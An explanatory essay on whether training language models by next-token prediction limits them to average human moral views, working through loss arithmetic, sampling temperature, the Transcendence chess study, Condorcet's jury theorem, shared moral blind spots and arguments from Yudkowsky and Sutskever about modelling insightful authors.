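# Does next-token prediction cap language models at average human moral views?

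## What does next-token prediction train a model to do?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from text that people wrote. In the first stage of training, a model learns to predict each word in an enormous quantity of this text from the words before it. The most common use of these models is personal advice and support, according to Jurafsky and Martin's textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2026). Some of that advice is moral, and people disagree about how good it can be when the models learn from human writing.

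In April 2026, Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford released talkie, a model trained only on English text published before 1931 (Willison, *Introducing talkie*, 2026). Suppose that most authors in its training data who mention the caning of schoolchildren accept it, that a few reformers call it cruel, and that somebody asks the model whether it is wrong to cane a pupil.

The cap claim is that a model trained to predict human text cannot make better moral judgments than the average writer of that text. On this view, if most of those writers accepted caning, the model would predict their text best by accepting it too, and nothing in its training would lead it to a better view.

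The reply is that predicting text well requires modelling every kind of author, including the most insightful, so the model must learn the reformer's way of reasoning as well as the headmaster's. A suitable prompt can then elicit the reformer's reasoning.

Both arguments depend on what the training does, which is fairly well understood. This section leaves open what makes one moral answer better than another.

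### The loss, and where it is lowest

A token is a word or a piece of a word, and the corpus is the body of text a model is trained on. Most of a modern corpus comes from the web, with books, Wikipedia, academic papers and code added. Dolma, an open English corpus, has three trillion tokens, according to Jurafsky and Martin. Talkie's corpus has 260 billion.

At each position in the corpus the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. In the textbook's simplified example, the text so far is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". The training program then looks up the token that actually comes next and computes the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token. If the next word is "all", the loss is −ln 0.44, or about 0.82. If it is "that", the loss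 is about 2.53. Over a stretch of T tokens the program averages these:

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p(w_{t+1} \mid w_1,\dots,w_t)$$

It then nudges the model's internal numbers in whatever direction lowers the average, and repeats this over the whole corpus. This is next-token prediction.

Suppose the words "Caning a pupil is" occur many times in the corpus, followed by "acceptable" in 70% of cases and "wrong" in 30%. If the model gives "acceptable" a probability of q and "wrong" a probability of 1 − q, its average loss on the next word is −0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q).

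| Probability given to "acceptable" | Average loss |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.693 |
| 0.70 | 0.611 |
| 0.90 | 0.765 |
| 0.99 | 1.389 |

If 70% of the text expresses the majority view, a model minimizes its average loss by giving that view a probability of exactly 0.70. A model that is nearly certain of the majority view has a slightly lower loss seven times in ten but a much higher loss the other three. A probability of 0.50 also gives a higher average loss. The same principle holds generally because, as *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) sets out, the cross-entropy loss equals a constant plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from those of the data. The constant is the unpredictability of the text itself (0.611 here), which no model can remove. The divergence is zero only when the two sets of probabilities match.

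So the best possible predictor of this corpus gives both views in proportion to how often they appear, rather than always giving the majority view or a compromise between the two. Its predictions don't depend on whether caning is in fact wrong. Jurafsky and Martin make the same point about facts, noting that nothing in this kind of training ensures that the generated text is true.

Real models only approximate the minimum, but there is evidence that they get close in at least one respect. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) reason that if a model put 70% of its probability on answers that were right only 60% of the time, a simple downward adjustment would reduce the loss, and training should rarely miss such an easy improvement. They tested models of half a billion to 70 billion parameters on four sets of questions. When models trained only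 on next-token prediction answered in a word or a sentence, their confidence tracked their accuracy well. Unlike moral questions about caning, those questions have answer keys, so the finding carries over to ethics only as evidence that models match probabilities to frequencies, not that their moral views are right.

The loss also doesn't specify how a model reaches its predictions. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* cites Anthropic research on how Claude predicts where a line of text will break. The researchers found that the model represents positions along the line as points on a helix in six-dimensional space, and compares them by rotating the helix. The essay draws an analogy to evolution, which selected human brains for survival and reproduction, though people also use them to do arithmetic.

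### Conditioning and temperature

The 70/30 split is specific to one opening. After a different opening, the proportions in the corpus are different, and so are a well-trained model's probabilities. For example, after "The reformer told the meeting that caning a pupil is", the word "wrong" might follow 95 times in 100. Changing what a model predicts by changing the preceding text is called conditioning, and a prompt is text that someone supplies for this purpose.

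The essay *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?* describes asking the language model Talkie "what year is it?" in 100 separate runs. The median answer was around 1860, seventy years before the end of Talkie's training corpus. A prompt in a modern style produced verse closer to that of the 1920s, and one in an eighteenth-century style produced an older rhyme scheme.

To generate text, a program draws a token according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. Before each draw, the program divides the model's raw scores by the sampling temperature (τ) and converts the results into probabilities. A temperature of 1 leaves the learned probabilities unchanged. In the textbook's four-word example, lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the probability of the most likely word from 0.44 to 0.59, and lowering it to 0.1 raises that probability to 0.95.

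In the caning example, the same arithmetic gives "acceptable" 84% of the time at a temperature of 0.5. At 0.1, "wrong" comes up about once in 4,800 draws. The view found in nearly a third of the corpus has almost disappeared from the output, although the model has not changed. Whether this makes the answers more accurate depends on whether the majority was right.

### Base models and assistants

A model trained only on next-token prediction is called a base model. When given a question, it continues the text, which may mean answering the question or adding more questions. Developers turn a base model into an assistant through post-training. Jurafsky and Martin describe two stages of post-training. The model first trains on example instructions with good responses, then on pairs of responses that people have marked as better and worse.

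Even a model built from old books goes through something like this. According to talkie-lm's release page, *talkie 13b*, the chat version learned from question-and-answer pairs drawn from etiquette manuals, letter-writing manuals and encyclopedias, and then from another language model's ratings. The "Vintage LLMs" essay says this makes the chat version sound more late Victorian than 1920s, though the base model covers the 1920s perfectly well. The chat version's answer to a question about caning would therefore reflect the etiquette manuals as well as the pretraining corpus.

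Post-training also distorts the proportions a model learns from next-token prediction. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked models to produce outcomes in stated proportions and measured the gap between the results and the target on a scale from 0 (a perfect match) to 1. For OLMo-2, whose developers publish every training stage, the gap was 0.236 for the base model and grew at each later stage, ending at 0.442. Extra training on ordinary, non-instruction text did not cause this kind of damage in another model, Qwen2.5. The base models were not very reliable either, and all of them failed when the target had five possible outcomes.

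Something similar happens with real opinions. In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) had three base models and their post-trained counterparts answer 59 economic survey questions as individual respondents would. The base models' answers were closer to the human distribution in every comparison. On one of the two measures, though, the base models beat spreading guesses evenly across the options in only 11 of 21 cases. The post-trained models did worse mainly because they kept giving nearly identical answers, and raising the temperature did not fix this.

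*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) compared base and post-trained versions across 14 models and found that the internal structure separating moral concepts arises during pretraining, and that post-training then changes parts of it. *Value Drifts* (2025) found that training on example responses generally sets the values a model expresses in its answers. The direction of the change is hard to predict. In *Whose Norms?* (2026), post-training moved Llama models towards letting personal preference override a cultural norm, but moved DeepSeek and Mistral models towards following the norm.

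This matters for the cap claim because the claim is about next-token prediction, while most published tests use assistants, for practical reasons. Base models do badly on rating-scale questions, as *Value Entanglement* (2026) notes, and *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) compares only post-trained models because reliable evaluation needs a model that follows instructions. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) did include a base model but could test it only through plain text completion. That format gives misleading results for chat models, so the paper does not treat the result as a validated comparison with the assistant. Outsiders cannot make the comparison for the strongest systems because their developers do not release the base versions. An assistant's answer about caning, whether conventional or enlightened, may come from the corpus, the example responses, or the raters.

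### Three meanings of "average"

"The average of its sources" could refer to the mean opinion of a population, the most common view in the corpus, or the answer a model usually gives.

Suppose the 100 adults in a town rate caning from 0 (entirely acceptable) to 10 (gravely wrong). Seventy-five have mild doubts, rate it 5, and hardly ever write anything. Fifteen prolific writers defend it and rate it 1, while ten equally prolific reformers rate it 9. The mean rating is 4.8. If the 25 writers produce 97% of the town's text, the most common view in the corpus is a rating of 1, expressed in 58% of the text. But if a base model trained on that corpus is given the question "Is it wrong to cane a pupil?", the most likely continuation could well express a rating of 9, because reformers open their pamphlets with that question and people who are content with caning seldom raise it. "No better than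 average" could therefore refer to a rating of 4.8, 1 or 9, depending on which average is meant.

The 97% figure comes from Pew Research Center's *The Behaviors and Attitudes of U.S. Adults on Twitter*, which found that the most active quarter of users produced 97% of all tweets by American adults over three months in 2021, though most of these were replies or retweets. The median user in the other three quarters posted nothing in a typical month.

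People also hold back what they think. *Mapping the Spiral of Silence* (Zhao, Yang and Bernstein, 2025) surveyed members of twelve political communities on Reddit and found that those who believed they were in the minority stayed silent 72.1% of the time. On r/politics, 58.6% of active members leaned liberal, but 74.4% of the shared content did. That content consists of links to news articles, so the figure measures what members pass on more than what they write. *Silence and Noise* (Wang, Carpenetti and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 390 social media users and found that people often adjusted their posts towards what they took to be the group's norm. For an accepted practice like caning, this would make dissent rarer in the training text than in people's minds. Dissent could also be more common in the text, because some campaigners speak up whatever the majority thinks, and they write a lot.

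Developers then filter the text, often in favour of material resembling Wikipedia and books. Authors from the United States and other rich countries are over-represented even before this filtering. Historical text also depends on whose writing was printed and survived. *History LLMs* (Göttlich, Loibner and Voth) repeats a warning that models of this kind condense an archive and carry over its gaps. The "Vintage LLMs" essay reports asking 70 runs of talkie for their profession, age and home. The replies overwhelmingly described men, often in London, with occupations such as physician and journalist, so talkie's average is not the average person of 1930.

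### What a model can produce and what it produces by default

A model's usual answer is also a poor guide to the range of answers it could give. Jang and colleagues told GPT-4o, an OpenAI assistant, to output A with a probability of 70% and B with 30%. It returned A in all 200 calls, but when asked in a single call to describe the distribution, it gave 70 and 30. It may have been repeating the numbers in its instructions, but their test on 100 real opinion questions provides stronger evidence. When the model answered as a series of imaginary respondents, its pooled answers differed from the survey results by 0.46 on the same 0-to-1 scale. When it estimated how the public would answer, the difference was 0.22. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) also finds that the percentages a model states for a group match the distribution of human opinion better than the probabilities behind its own answers.

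An assistant might therefore call caning acceptable a hundred times in a row and still be able to report that three in ten writers condemned it, or write out the reformer's argument on request. But an assistant that can report the reformer's view may still be unable to tell that it is the better one.

The claim that next-token prediction caps a language model at average human moral views can be about the answers the model gives by default or the best answers it is able to give. Asking a base model a plain question many times at a temperature of 1 is a fair test of its defaults. Testing its ability means looking for the best answer that any prompt can bring out, and a researcher who fails to get a good answer may just not have found the right prompt.

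## Does imitating many people produce the average of their moral views?

Some critics of AI apply the cap claim specifically to morality. In 2021, Liwei Jiang and colleagues built Delphi, a language model trained on crowd-workers' judgments to give moral verdicts on situations that users describe. Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, argued that even with a very low cross-entropy loss, such a model can at best be expected to match a poll of the people who supplied the judgments, taken at the time they supplied them. *Does Moral Code have a Moral Code?* (2022) tested Delphi with standard morality questionnaires and found that its answers, with some inconsistencies, mirrored the moral principles of the annotators' demographic groups.

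The philosopher Shannon Vallor argues more broadly, in a 2024 interview with New Humanist, that a language model is a mirror made of mathematics. It can reflect only the past, Vallor argues, so people who hope machines will make wiser decisions than humans have made will be disappointed. Smith and Bakiner (2025), in a review of Vallor's book *The AI Mirror*, accept that AI is a conservative technology in the simple sense that it replicates existing patterns.

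Both arguments assume that an imitator can't outdo the people it imitates. A group of machine-learning researchers has proved a version of that assumption and shown where it fails.

### The proof for a perfect imitator

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, start with k sources. Given an input x, such as a chess position or a moral question, source i gives answer y with probability f_i(y|x). A reward function r(x, y) assigns each answer a number, in the simplest case 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A source's score, R, is its expected reward, averaged over a set of test questions.

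The training data come from a lottery. Someone draws a question, picks one of the k sources at random, and records that source's answer. Every source has the same chance of being picked on every question, so the probability of each answer in the data is the plain average of the sources' probabilities:

$$\bar f(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} f_i(y \mid x)$$

The learner has unlimited data of this kind and can fit any function to it, so it reaches the lowest possible loss and its probabilities match this mixture exactly. Zhang and colleagues call it transcendence when the model scores higher than its best source.

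Their Proposition 1 rules this out at a temperature of 1. On a single question, the model's expected reward is the probability of each answer times the reward for that answer, added up. Each of those probabilities is an average over the sources, and the rewards are fixed numbers, so the total is the average of the sources' own expected rewards. Averaging over all the test questions doesn't change this. Therefore

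$$R(\hat f) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(f_i) \le \max_i R(f_i)$$

where f̂ is the learned model. The last step holds because an average can't be larger than the largest number in it.

Suppose three authors judge 90%, 60% and 30% of a set of moral questions correctly. A perfect imitator of all three gets 60%, which is better than the worst author but much worse than the best.

This result is stronger than most defenders of the cap claim ask for, because the imitator's score exactly equals the average of its sources' scores. More text of the same kind or a bigger network won't raise the score, since the model in the proof already imitates perfectly. The proof also doesn't depend on what the reward measures, so it applies to moral judgment as much as to chess, provided that some moral answers really are better than others.

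However, the proof averages scores, not opinions. The imitator still expresses each view as often as its sources do, rather than a compromise between the views.

The proof's weak point is its assumption that every source is equally likely on every question. It changes little if some authors simply write far more than others. If one of them supplies half the text on every subject, the model's score becomes a weighted average, which still can't exceed the best source's score. But the proof fails if good judges write more on the questions they judge well, a case Zhang and colleagues leave to future work.

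### Low temperature as a majority vote

Proposition 1 concerns a model that samples from the probabilities it learned. Chatbots often run at a lower temperature, which can change the result completely.

Sampling at temperature τ amounts to raising each probability to the power 1/τ and then rescaling them to add up to 1. At a temperature of 0.5, this squares each probability before rescaling. As τ approaches 0, all of the probability moves to the answer that was most likely to begin with. Zhang and colleagues write the rule slightly differently, which changes the probabilities at intermediate temperatures but not the limit at zero.

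By their Proposition 2, a model beats its best source at every sufficiently low temperature if and only if a model that always gives the most likely answer beats that source. This is because the first model's score approaches the second's as the temperature falls, so if the second model's score is above the best source's, the first's will be too at any temperature close enough to zero.

The most likely answer is also the winner of a vote among the sources. Each source contributes an equal share of the total probability, either all on one answer or split among several. The mixture adds up the shares for each answer, and sampling at a temperature near 0 picks the answer with the largest total. When there are only two possible answers and no source ever varies its answer, this is an ordinary majority vote.

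A vote can be right even when every voter is usually wrong. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with two sources that make different mistakes. To put numbers on this, suppose two chess players each find the right move in a certain position 40% of the time, but otherwise one loses a rook and the other loses a bishop. At a temperature of 1, a model that imitates an equal mixture of the two plays the right move 40% of the time and each blunder 30% of the time. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the right move's share to 47%, and that share approaches 100% as the temperature approaches 0.

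The same is true of a single source that makes random slips. A schoolmaster might think caning is wrong but slip and defend it in one letter out of five. A model trained on his letters and sampled at a temperature near 0 would condemn caning every time, making it more consistent than the schoolmaster but no wiser.

### The chess experiment

Zhang and colleagues then tested the theory on games by real chess players. They trained models with 50 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), which is tiny for a language model. The games came from a database of about a billion played on the free chess server Lichess from January to October 2023. They trained each model only on games by players rated below a cap of 1000, 1300 or 1500.

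The models received each game as a string of characters, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6", and learned to predict the next character. They got no picture of the board, no list of rules and no player ratings. To rate a trained model, the researchers had it play 100 games against each of three levels of Stockfish, a chess program. They counted a game as lost if the model failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

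At a temperature of 0.001, the models with caps of 1000 and 1300 both played at a rating of around 1500, so the model capped at 1000 was nearly 500 points better than any player it had learned from. At a temperature of 1 this advantage disappeared, as Proposition 1 predicts. The model capped at 1500 did not outperform the players it had learned from.

Most of the improvement came from a small number of positions. Over 100 games by the model with the lowest cap, reducing the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised Stockfish's estimate of the model's chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per move, and by more than 5 points in some positions. The model's move also matched Stockfish's first choice 29.6% of the time, up from 22.6%. This pattern is what we would expect from a vote among weak players, who play reasonably for most of the game and don't all blunder in the same positions.

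Zhang and colleagues think the third model failed because its sources were too similar. Voting removes an error only if other sources don't make it, so the method needs a diverse set of players. The researchers measured diversity by how widely players' moves varied in common positions, and found that it was highest in the games capped at 1000 and lowest in those capped at 1500. In their view, a player rated 1000 resembles a player rated 1500 who makes random mistakes, but the same is not true of players rated 1500 and 2000. The 1500-rated player's remaining errors come from things that other players at that level don't understand either.

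The explanation is plausible, but three datasets can't establish it. The measure covers mainly openings and endgames, because most positions after about move 16 occur only once. Two of the models levelled off near 1500 and the third didn't pass it, so there could be a limit to how well a network of this size can play from move lists. A separate simulation supports the diversity account more directly. Five artificial sources labelled data with varying amounts of random error, and the model trained on their labels beat the best of them when the sources were diverse and the temperature was low.

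Zhang and colleagues present their finding as a way of removing errors, and say it is no evidence that a model can devise solutions that no human expert could.

### Sixty authors in a hundred, and thirty

Suppose caning is wrong and 100 authors have each written one verdict on it. The table shows how the probability that a perfect imitator answers correctly depends on how many of the authors did.

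| Temperature | 60 of 100 authors right | 30 of 100 authors right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 16% |
| 0.25 | 84% | 3% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 0.02% |
| Near 0 | 100% | 0% |

Lowering the temperature moves both columns away from the average, in opposite directions. The model of the first group becomes better than its average author, while the model of the second group is much worse than its average author at any temperature well below 1. So the cap claim, taken literally, is wrong about both groups.

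A single question isn't enough to show transcendence, because the 60 authors who are right already have a perfect score on it. An example with five authors and five moral questions can show it. The first author is wrong about questions 1 and 2, the second about 2 and 3, and so on round to the fifth, who is wrong about 5 and 1. Each author scores 60%. But three of the five authors answer each question correctly, so an imitator sampled at a temperature near 0 gets all five questions right and outscores every author.

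If all five authors are instead wrong about questions 1 and 2, each still scores 60%. The imitator also scores 60% at any temperature, because the authors all agree and a vote among them can't correct their errors.

The worst case is a society where most people share the same moral errors and a minority avoids them. Suppose that three of the five authors are wrong about questions 1, 2 and 3, and the other two are right about everything. The authors' average score is 64%. At a temperature near 0, the imitator gives the majority's answer to each question and scores 40%. It has learned the right answers to questions 1, 2 and 3 from the other two, but it doesn't give them.

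### Condorcet's jury theorem

The mathematics behind this dates to 1785, when the Marquis de Condorcet considered a group that votes between two options, one of which is correct. Each member votes independently and has the same probability p of choosing correctly. As the group grows, the probability that the majority is right rises toward 1 if p is above one half and falls toward 0 if p is below one half.

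If each member of a group votes independently and has a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right 65% of the time in a group of three and about 98% of the time in a group of 101. If each member has a 30% chance, the majority is right 22% of the time in a group of three and less than once in 10,000 votes in a group of 101. A corpus has so many authors that if they voted independently and were even slightly better than chance, their majority would almost always be right.

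One condition of the theorem is that a correct option exists. In *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann call this the main metaphysical assumption behind all such results. Talat and colleagues deny that morality meets this condition in the way other subjects do. They describe a contest in which people guessed the weight of an ox and the mean guess was very close to the truth. They argue that treating moral questions the same way is a category error, because anyone can check an ox's weight, whereas a moral question has no single answer that people can verify empirically.

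That is a good reason to distrust a poll as proof of a moral view, but "no better than average" is still meaningless without a moral standard. Talat and colleagues apply one when they call discrimination against Roma people unethical while noting that most people in parts of Europe hold anti-Roma views.

### When the wrong answers scatter

With more than two options, the right answer can be the most common one without having a majority. For *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025), Abreu, Zhang and colleagues invented a world of people, places and occupations, and simulated authors who each knew only some of the facts about it. Where an author didn't know a fact, the researchers substituted a wrong name of the same type, such as one country for another. They then trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on what the simulated authors wrote.

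With 100 authors who each had only 20% of the facts right, the model answered more than 80% of queries correctly at a temperature of 0. On a typical fact, about 20 authors give the right name and the other 80 give many different wrong ones, so the right name is the most common. At a temperature of 1, the model's accuracy stayed close to the authors' accuracy.

This often isn't possible with moral questions. "Is it wrong to cane a pupil?" has only two answers, so if 70 authors get it wrong, they all give the same wrong answer. A more open question, such as what a teacher should do about a pupil who keeps disrupting lessons, can be answered wrongly in many different ways. A low-temperature model might therefore be better at advising people what to do than at judging whether an accepted practice is wrong. So far this is only a prediction from the arithmetic.

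### When the errors are shared

Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that outside their simulation, people who don't know a subject often share the same misconceptions about it. Condorcet's theorem requires voters to be independent as well as competent, and Dietrich and List argue in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that real jurors usually aren't independent. Jurors all hear the same witnesses, so if the testimony is misleading, a larger jury is more likely to convict the wrong person.

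A formula in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the size of the effect. Let N voters each be right with probability p, and let ρ be the average correlation between one voter being right and another being right. The share of voters who are right then varies from question to question, with a variance of

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{N}\bigl(1 + (N-1)\rho\bigr)$$

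If ρ is zero, the variance shrinks towards zero as voters join. Otherwise it levels off at p(1 − p)ρ. If 100 independent voters are each right 60% of the time, the standard deviation of the share of right votes is 5 percentage points, and a wrong majority is rare. With a correlation of 0.2, the standard deviation is 22 points, so the share often drops below half. Adding another 9,900 voters reduces that standard deviation by less than half a point.

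In two studies of AI models, shared errors limited the benefit of combining votes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, and estimated that their nine votes carried about as much information as two independent ones. More complex ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the lost accuracy. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although at least one model was right on 98.4%.

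These voters were models, which learn from much the same text, so their errors may be more alike than those of human authors. But human authors also read each other's books and go to the same schools. Someone who defended caning in 1890 had probably gone to a school that used it and grown up among adults who considered it normal. A thousand such defences are much weaker evidence than a thousand independent judgments. Next-token prediction still counts each one in full, because its loss has no term for where an opinion came from.

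### Moral blind spots

A moral blind spot is a serious wrong that most people of a period don't recognise as one, so it is an error they share. Talat and colleagues give slavery in the nineteenth century and homophobia in the twentieth as examples, and see no reason to expect that later generations will judge present views more kindly. They quote John Stuart Mill's remark that a belief can be so universal in one age that rejecting it takes extraordinary genius and courage, yet seem absurd to a later age. They also argue that societies correct such beliefs through open dissent and debate, which a tally of existing opinions can't replace.

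At low temperature, a model gives the most common view rather than the mean, so "The Tyranny of the Mean" doesn't quite name the problem. The mean of a society's views on slavery would shift at least a little with every new abolitionist, but the most common view wouldn't change until abolitionists outnumbered every other group.

Felin and Holweg (2024) make the parallel argument about science. They imagine a language model trained in 1633 on everything written up to then. Almost all of the astronomy in its corpus would put the Earth at the centre of the universe, so its output would reject Galileo's view. It would be more likely to generate text endorsing astrology, which the astronomer Tycho Brahe had defended in print. Felin and Holweg's wider claim, that language models cannot produce new knowledge, is out of date, but the example still works for a model whose output depends only on how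 often people have asserted something. The result also depends on the sampling temperature. At a temperature of 1, the model would produce text supporting Copernicus about as often as the writers of the time did, which was rarely, and it would reproduce cranks' views at the rate they appeared in the corpus too.

Vallor's mirror has this property too. In the interview, Vallor describes human history as full of resistance and reinvention as well as cruelty, and contrasts this with machines that repeat old patterns. But the people who resisted also wrote things down, so a mirror of the whole record would include them. Sampling at low temperature removes them from the reflection. *ProgressGym*, a project on how AI might keep up with moral progress, warns that models can reinforce prevailing values in the people who use them, and so lock in mistaken ones. If those users' writing ends up in the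 next training corpus, the majority in it will be even larger.

Many other moral errors come from self-interest. People go easy on themselves, their friends and their own line of work. A landlord may see nothing wrong with a harsh eviction but be appalled by caning, while a headmaster may take the opposite view. Because people's interests differ, the landlord is outvoted on evictions and the headmaster on caning, so a model that pools many people's views can be fairer than either of them. Pooling stops helping when the people who write most of the text all benefit from the same wrong, as when slaveholders and their customers do most of the publishing.

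The counts alone don't show which kind of error is present. If 70 of 100 authors accept a practice, the counts are the same whether the other 30 are reformers or cranks.

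## Does predicting text require modelling its most insightful authors?

Counting verdicts leaves out everything else the authors wrote. A pamphlet that calls caning cruel also gives reasons and answers objections. If the verdict comes on page ten, a model predicting it has nine pages of evidence about the author. People who reject the cap claim emphasize this evidence and argue that a model has to learn how the author thinks to predict the rest of the pamphlet well.

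### Text that is harder to predict than to write

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that predicting a text can take more ability than writing it. He imagines a web page that lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by the two primes. Whoever made the page only had to multiply 89 by 97 to get 8,633. A model reading from left to right gets 8,633 first and has to factor it to predict the primes. Yudkowsky concedes that GPT models won't be able to do this when the primes are large.

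Everyday text can also be harder to predict than to write. The results section of a scientific paper reports the outcome of an experiment, and a news story reports the day's events, and perhaps nobody alive could have foreseen either. A person can spend an hour writing a rap battle that the model has to predict in real time. Someone making up nonsense words can say "mongo" without effort, but a predictor would need an extremely detailed model of that person to give "mongo" a 20% chance beforehand.

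*The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* (2026) borrows a medical example from Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Doctors write case histories of a new disease they don't understand. In one, a bat farmer comes in with a cough and later has a fever. A model could guess "fever" because coughs and fevers often appear together in text. To keep improving, though, it would need to learn how this particular disease develops, and it could end up with a better theory of the disease than any of the doctors had.

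A commenter on Yudkowsky's post agrees that training on human text doesn't limit a model to human ability, but disputes Yudkowsky's argument for this. Yudkowsky calls it a mathematical truth that the training task is harder than being a human. The commenter objects that this compares a task with a level of performance. Human brains also make predictions, for example about signals from the retina, but only well enough to get by, and a model likewise predicts text only as well as its size and training allow. Yudkowsky then endorsed a milder reading, on which predicting text is like playing chess or computing digits of pi, where human performance isn't the best possible. On that reading, the argument removes one reason to believe in a cap, but it doesn't show that any actual model exceeds human ability.

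Applying the argument to ethics raises a further difficulty. In the medical example, the disease causes the fever that the doctor records, whether or not the doctor understands it. But when an author writes "wrong" after "caning a pupil is", the word comes from the author's opinion, so a model gets better at predicting the verdict by learning what the author thinks, whether or not the author is right. The corpus also contains facts about caning, for example in memoirs by people whose teachers caned them, and a model that predicts those memoirs well may learn a lot that bears on the moral question.

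The rap battle is probably the closest of Yudkowsky's examples to moral writing, because the writer had time to work on it. A philosopher may likewise spend years on an argument. A model that could predict each step before reading it would have to be able to find those steps itself.

### Sutskever's wise person

In March 2023, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, whether next-token prediction could at most match human performance. Sutskever replied that you could ask a good enough model what a person with "great insight, wisdom, and capability" would do, even if no such person exists. Patel asked where the model would get that insight.

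Sutskever argued that a model could use the data of regular people to predict the behaviour of someone with a combination of characteristics that no real person has. People's thoughts, feelings and ideas produce their words, so a model that predicts the words well enough must have learned something about the thoughts behind them, and could apply that to the hypothetical person. Sutskever expected this to work "not indefinitely but to a pretty decent degree".

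This reply contains two claims. The first is that a model can represent the most insightful people who wrote its corpus and answer as they would. The second is that it can extrapolate past them to someone wiser than any of them. A person could accept that a model trained on text from before 1931 can argue about caning as well as the best reformers of the time, but doubt that it could reach a view none of them held. In a second interview with Patel, in November 2025, Sutskever suggested that models generalize inadequately, and that this might help explain why they do better on tests than in real use. This is a reason for caution about the second claim in particular.

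Representing the best authors is the more modest claim, and probability theory gives an exact account of how it could work.

### Working out who is writing

Suppose 5% of the authors in a corpus are reformers who condemn a certain practice 90% of the time, while the other 95% condemn it 10% of the time. With no context, a well-trained model condemns the practice with a probability of 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1, or 14%.

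Context changes this through Bayes's rule, which gives the odds that the writer is a reformer (R) and not one of the others (O) after seeing some text x:

$$\frac{P(R \mid x)}{P(O \mid x)} = \frac{P(R)}{P(O)} \times \frac{P(x \mid R)}{P(x \mid O)}$$

The odds that the author is a reformer start at 5 to 95. If a reformer would be 20 times as likely as another author to write the text so far, the odds rise to 100 to 95, a probability of about 51%. The model then condemns the practice about 51% of the time (0.51 × 0.9 + 0.49 × 0.1), because reformers condemn it 90% of the time and other authors 10%.

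| How many times likelier the context is from a reformer | Probability that the writer is a reformer | Probability of condemning the practice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no information) | 5% | 14% |
| 20 | 51% | 51% |
| 200 | 91% | 83% |
| 2,000 | 99% | 89% |

No context can raise the last column above 90%. Even if the model assigns a 100% probability to the writer being a reformer, it gives condemnation a probability of only 90%, because that is how often reformers condemn the practice. Zhang and colleagues proved that a perfect imitator scores exactly the average of its sources. That still holds here, but the context has narrowed the sources to the reformers.

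Small cues can add up to strong evidence. If five independent turns of phrase are each twice as likely to come from a reformer, together they make the context 32 times as likely to come from one. Such cues matter even more at a low sampling temperature. At a temperature near 0, the model in this example always produces text accepting the practice until the context is 19 times as likely to come from a reformer, and always produces text condemning the practice after that.

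Real models seem to update in roughly this way. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) gave a small assistant model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, up to 128 example answers typical of some character, such as a moral nihilist. They then measured how likely the model was to answer a new question in character. As the examples accumulated, the probability rose slowly, then steeply, then levelled off, following the curve Bayes's rule gives. Their formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with answers they had held back. To get this fit, they had to give later examples less weight than earlier ones, so the model doesn't treat each example as independent evidence.

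### What networks learn about their authors

The corpus rarely labels its authors as reformers or anything else, so a network has to pick up the distinction from the words alone. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) tests whether this happens in a very simple case, using a generated encyclopedia of 10,000 articles, each a list of ten statements by one author. A third of the authors believe one set of statements, a third believe another, and the rest believe both sets, even where they conflict. The articles don't state their authors' types.

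Andreas trained a small network on these articles and then fitted a simple classifier to its activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes text. Five tokens into an article, the classifier identified the type of author 98% of the time. Andreas could also control the network by starting it off with the average activations for the first type of author, and it then produced that type's statements 89% of the time. Without this intervention, the network wrote articles of all three types in roughly equal numbers. It had learned to write consistently as each type of author within an article, but did not express a single set of beliefs across articles.

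A similar result had already appeared with real text. As Andreas recounts, Radford and colleagues (including Sutskever) trained a network on 82 million Amazon product reviews in 2017 without showing it the star ratings. One unit in the network came to track whether the reviewer liked the product, and predicted a positive or negative rating with 92% accuracy. Setting that unit by hand made the network write favourable or hostile reviews.

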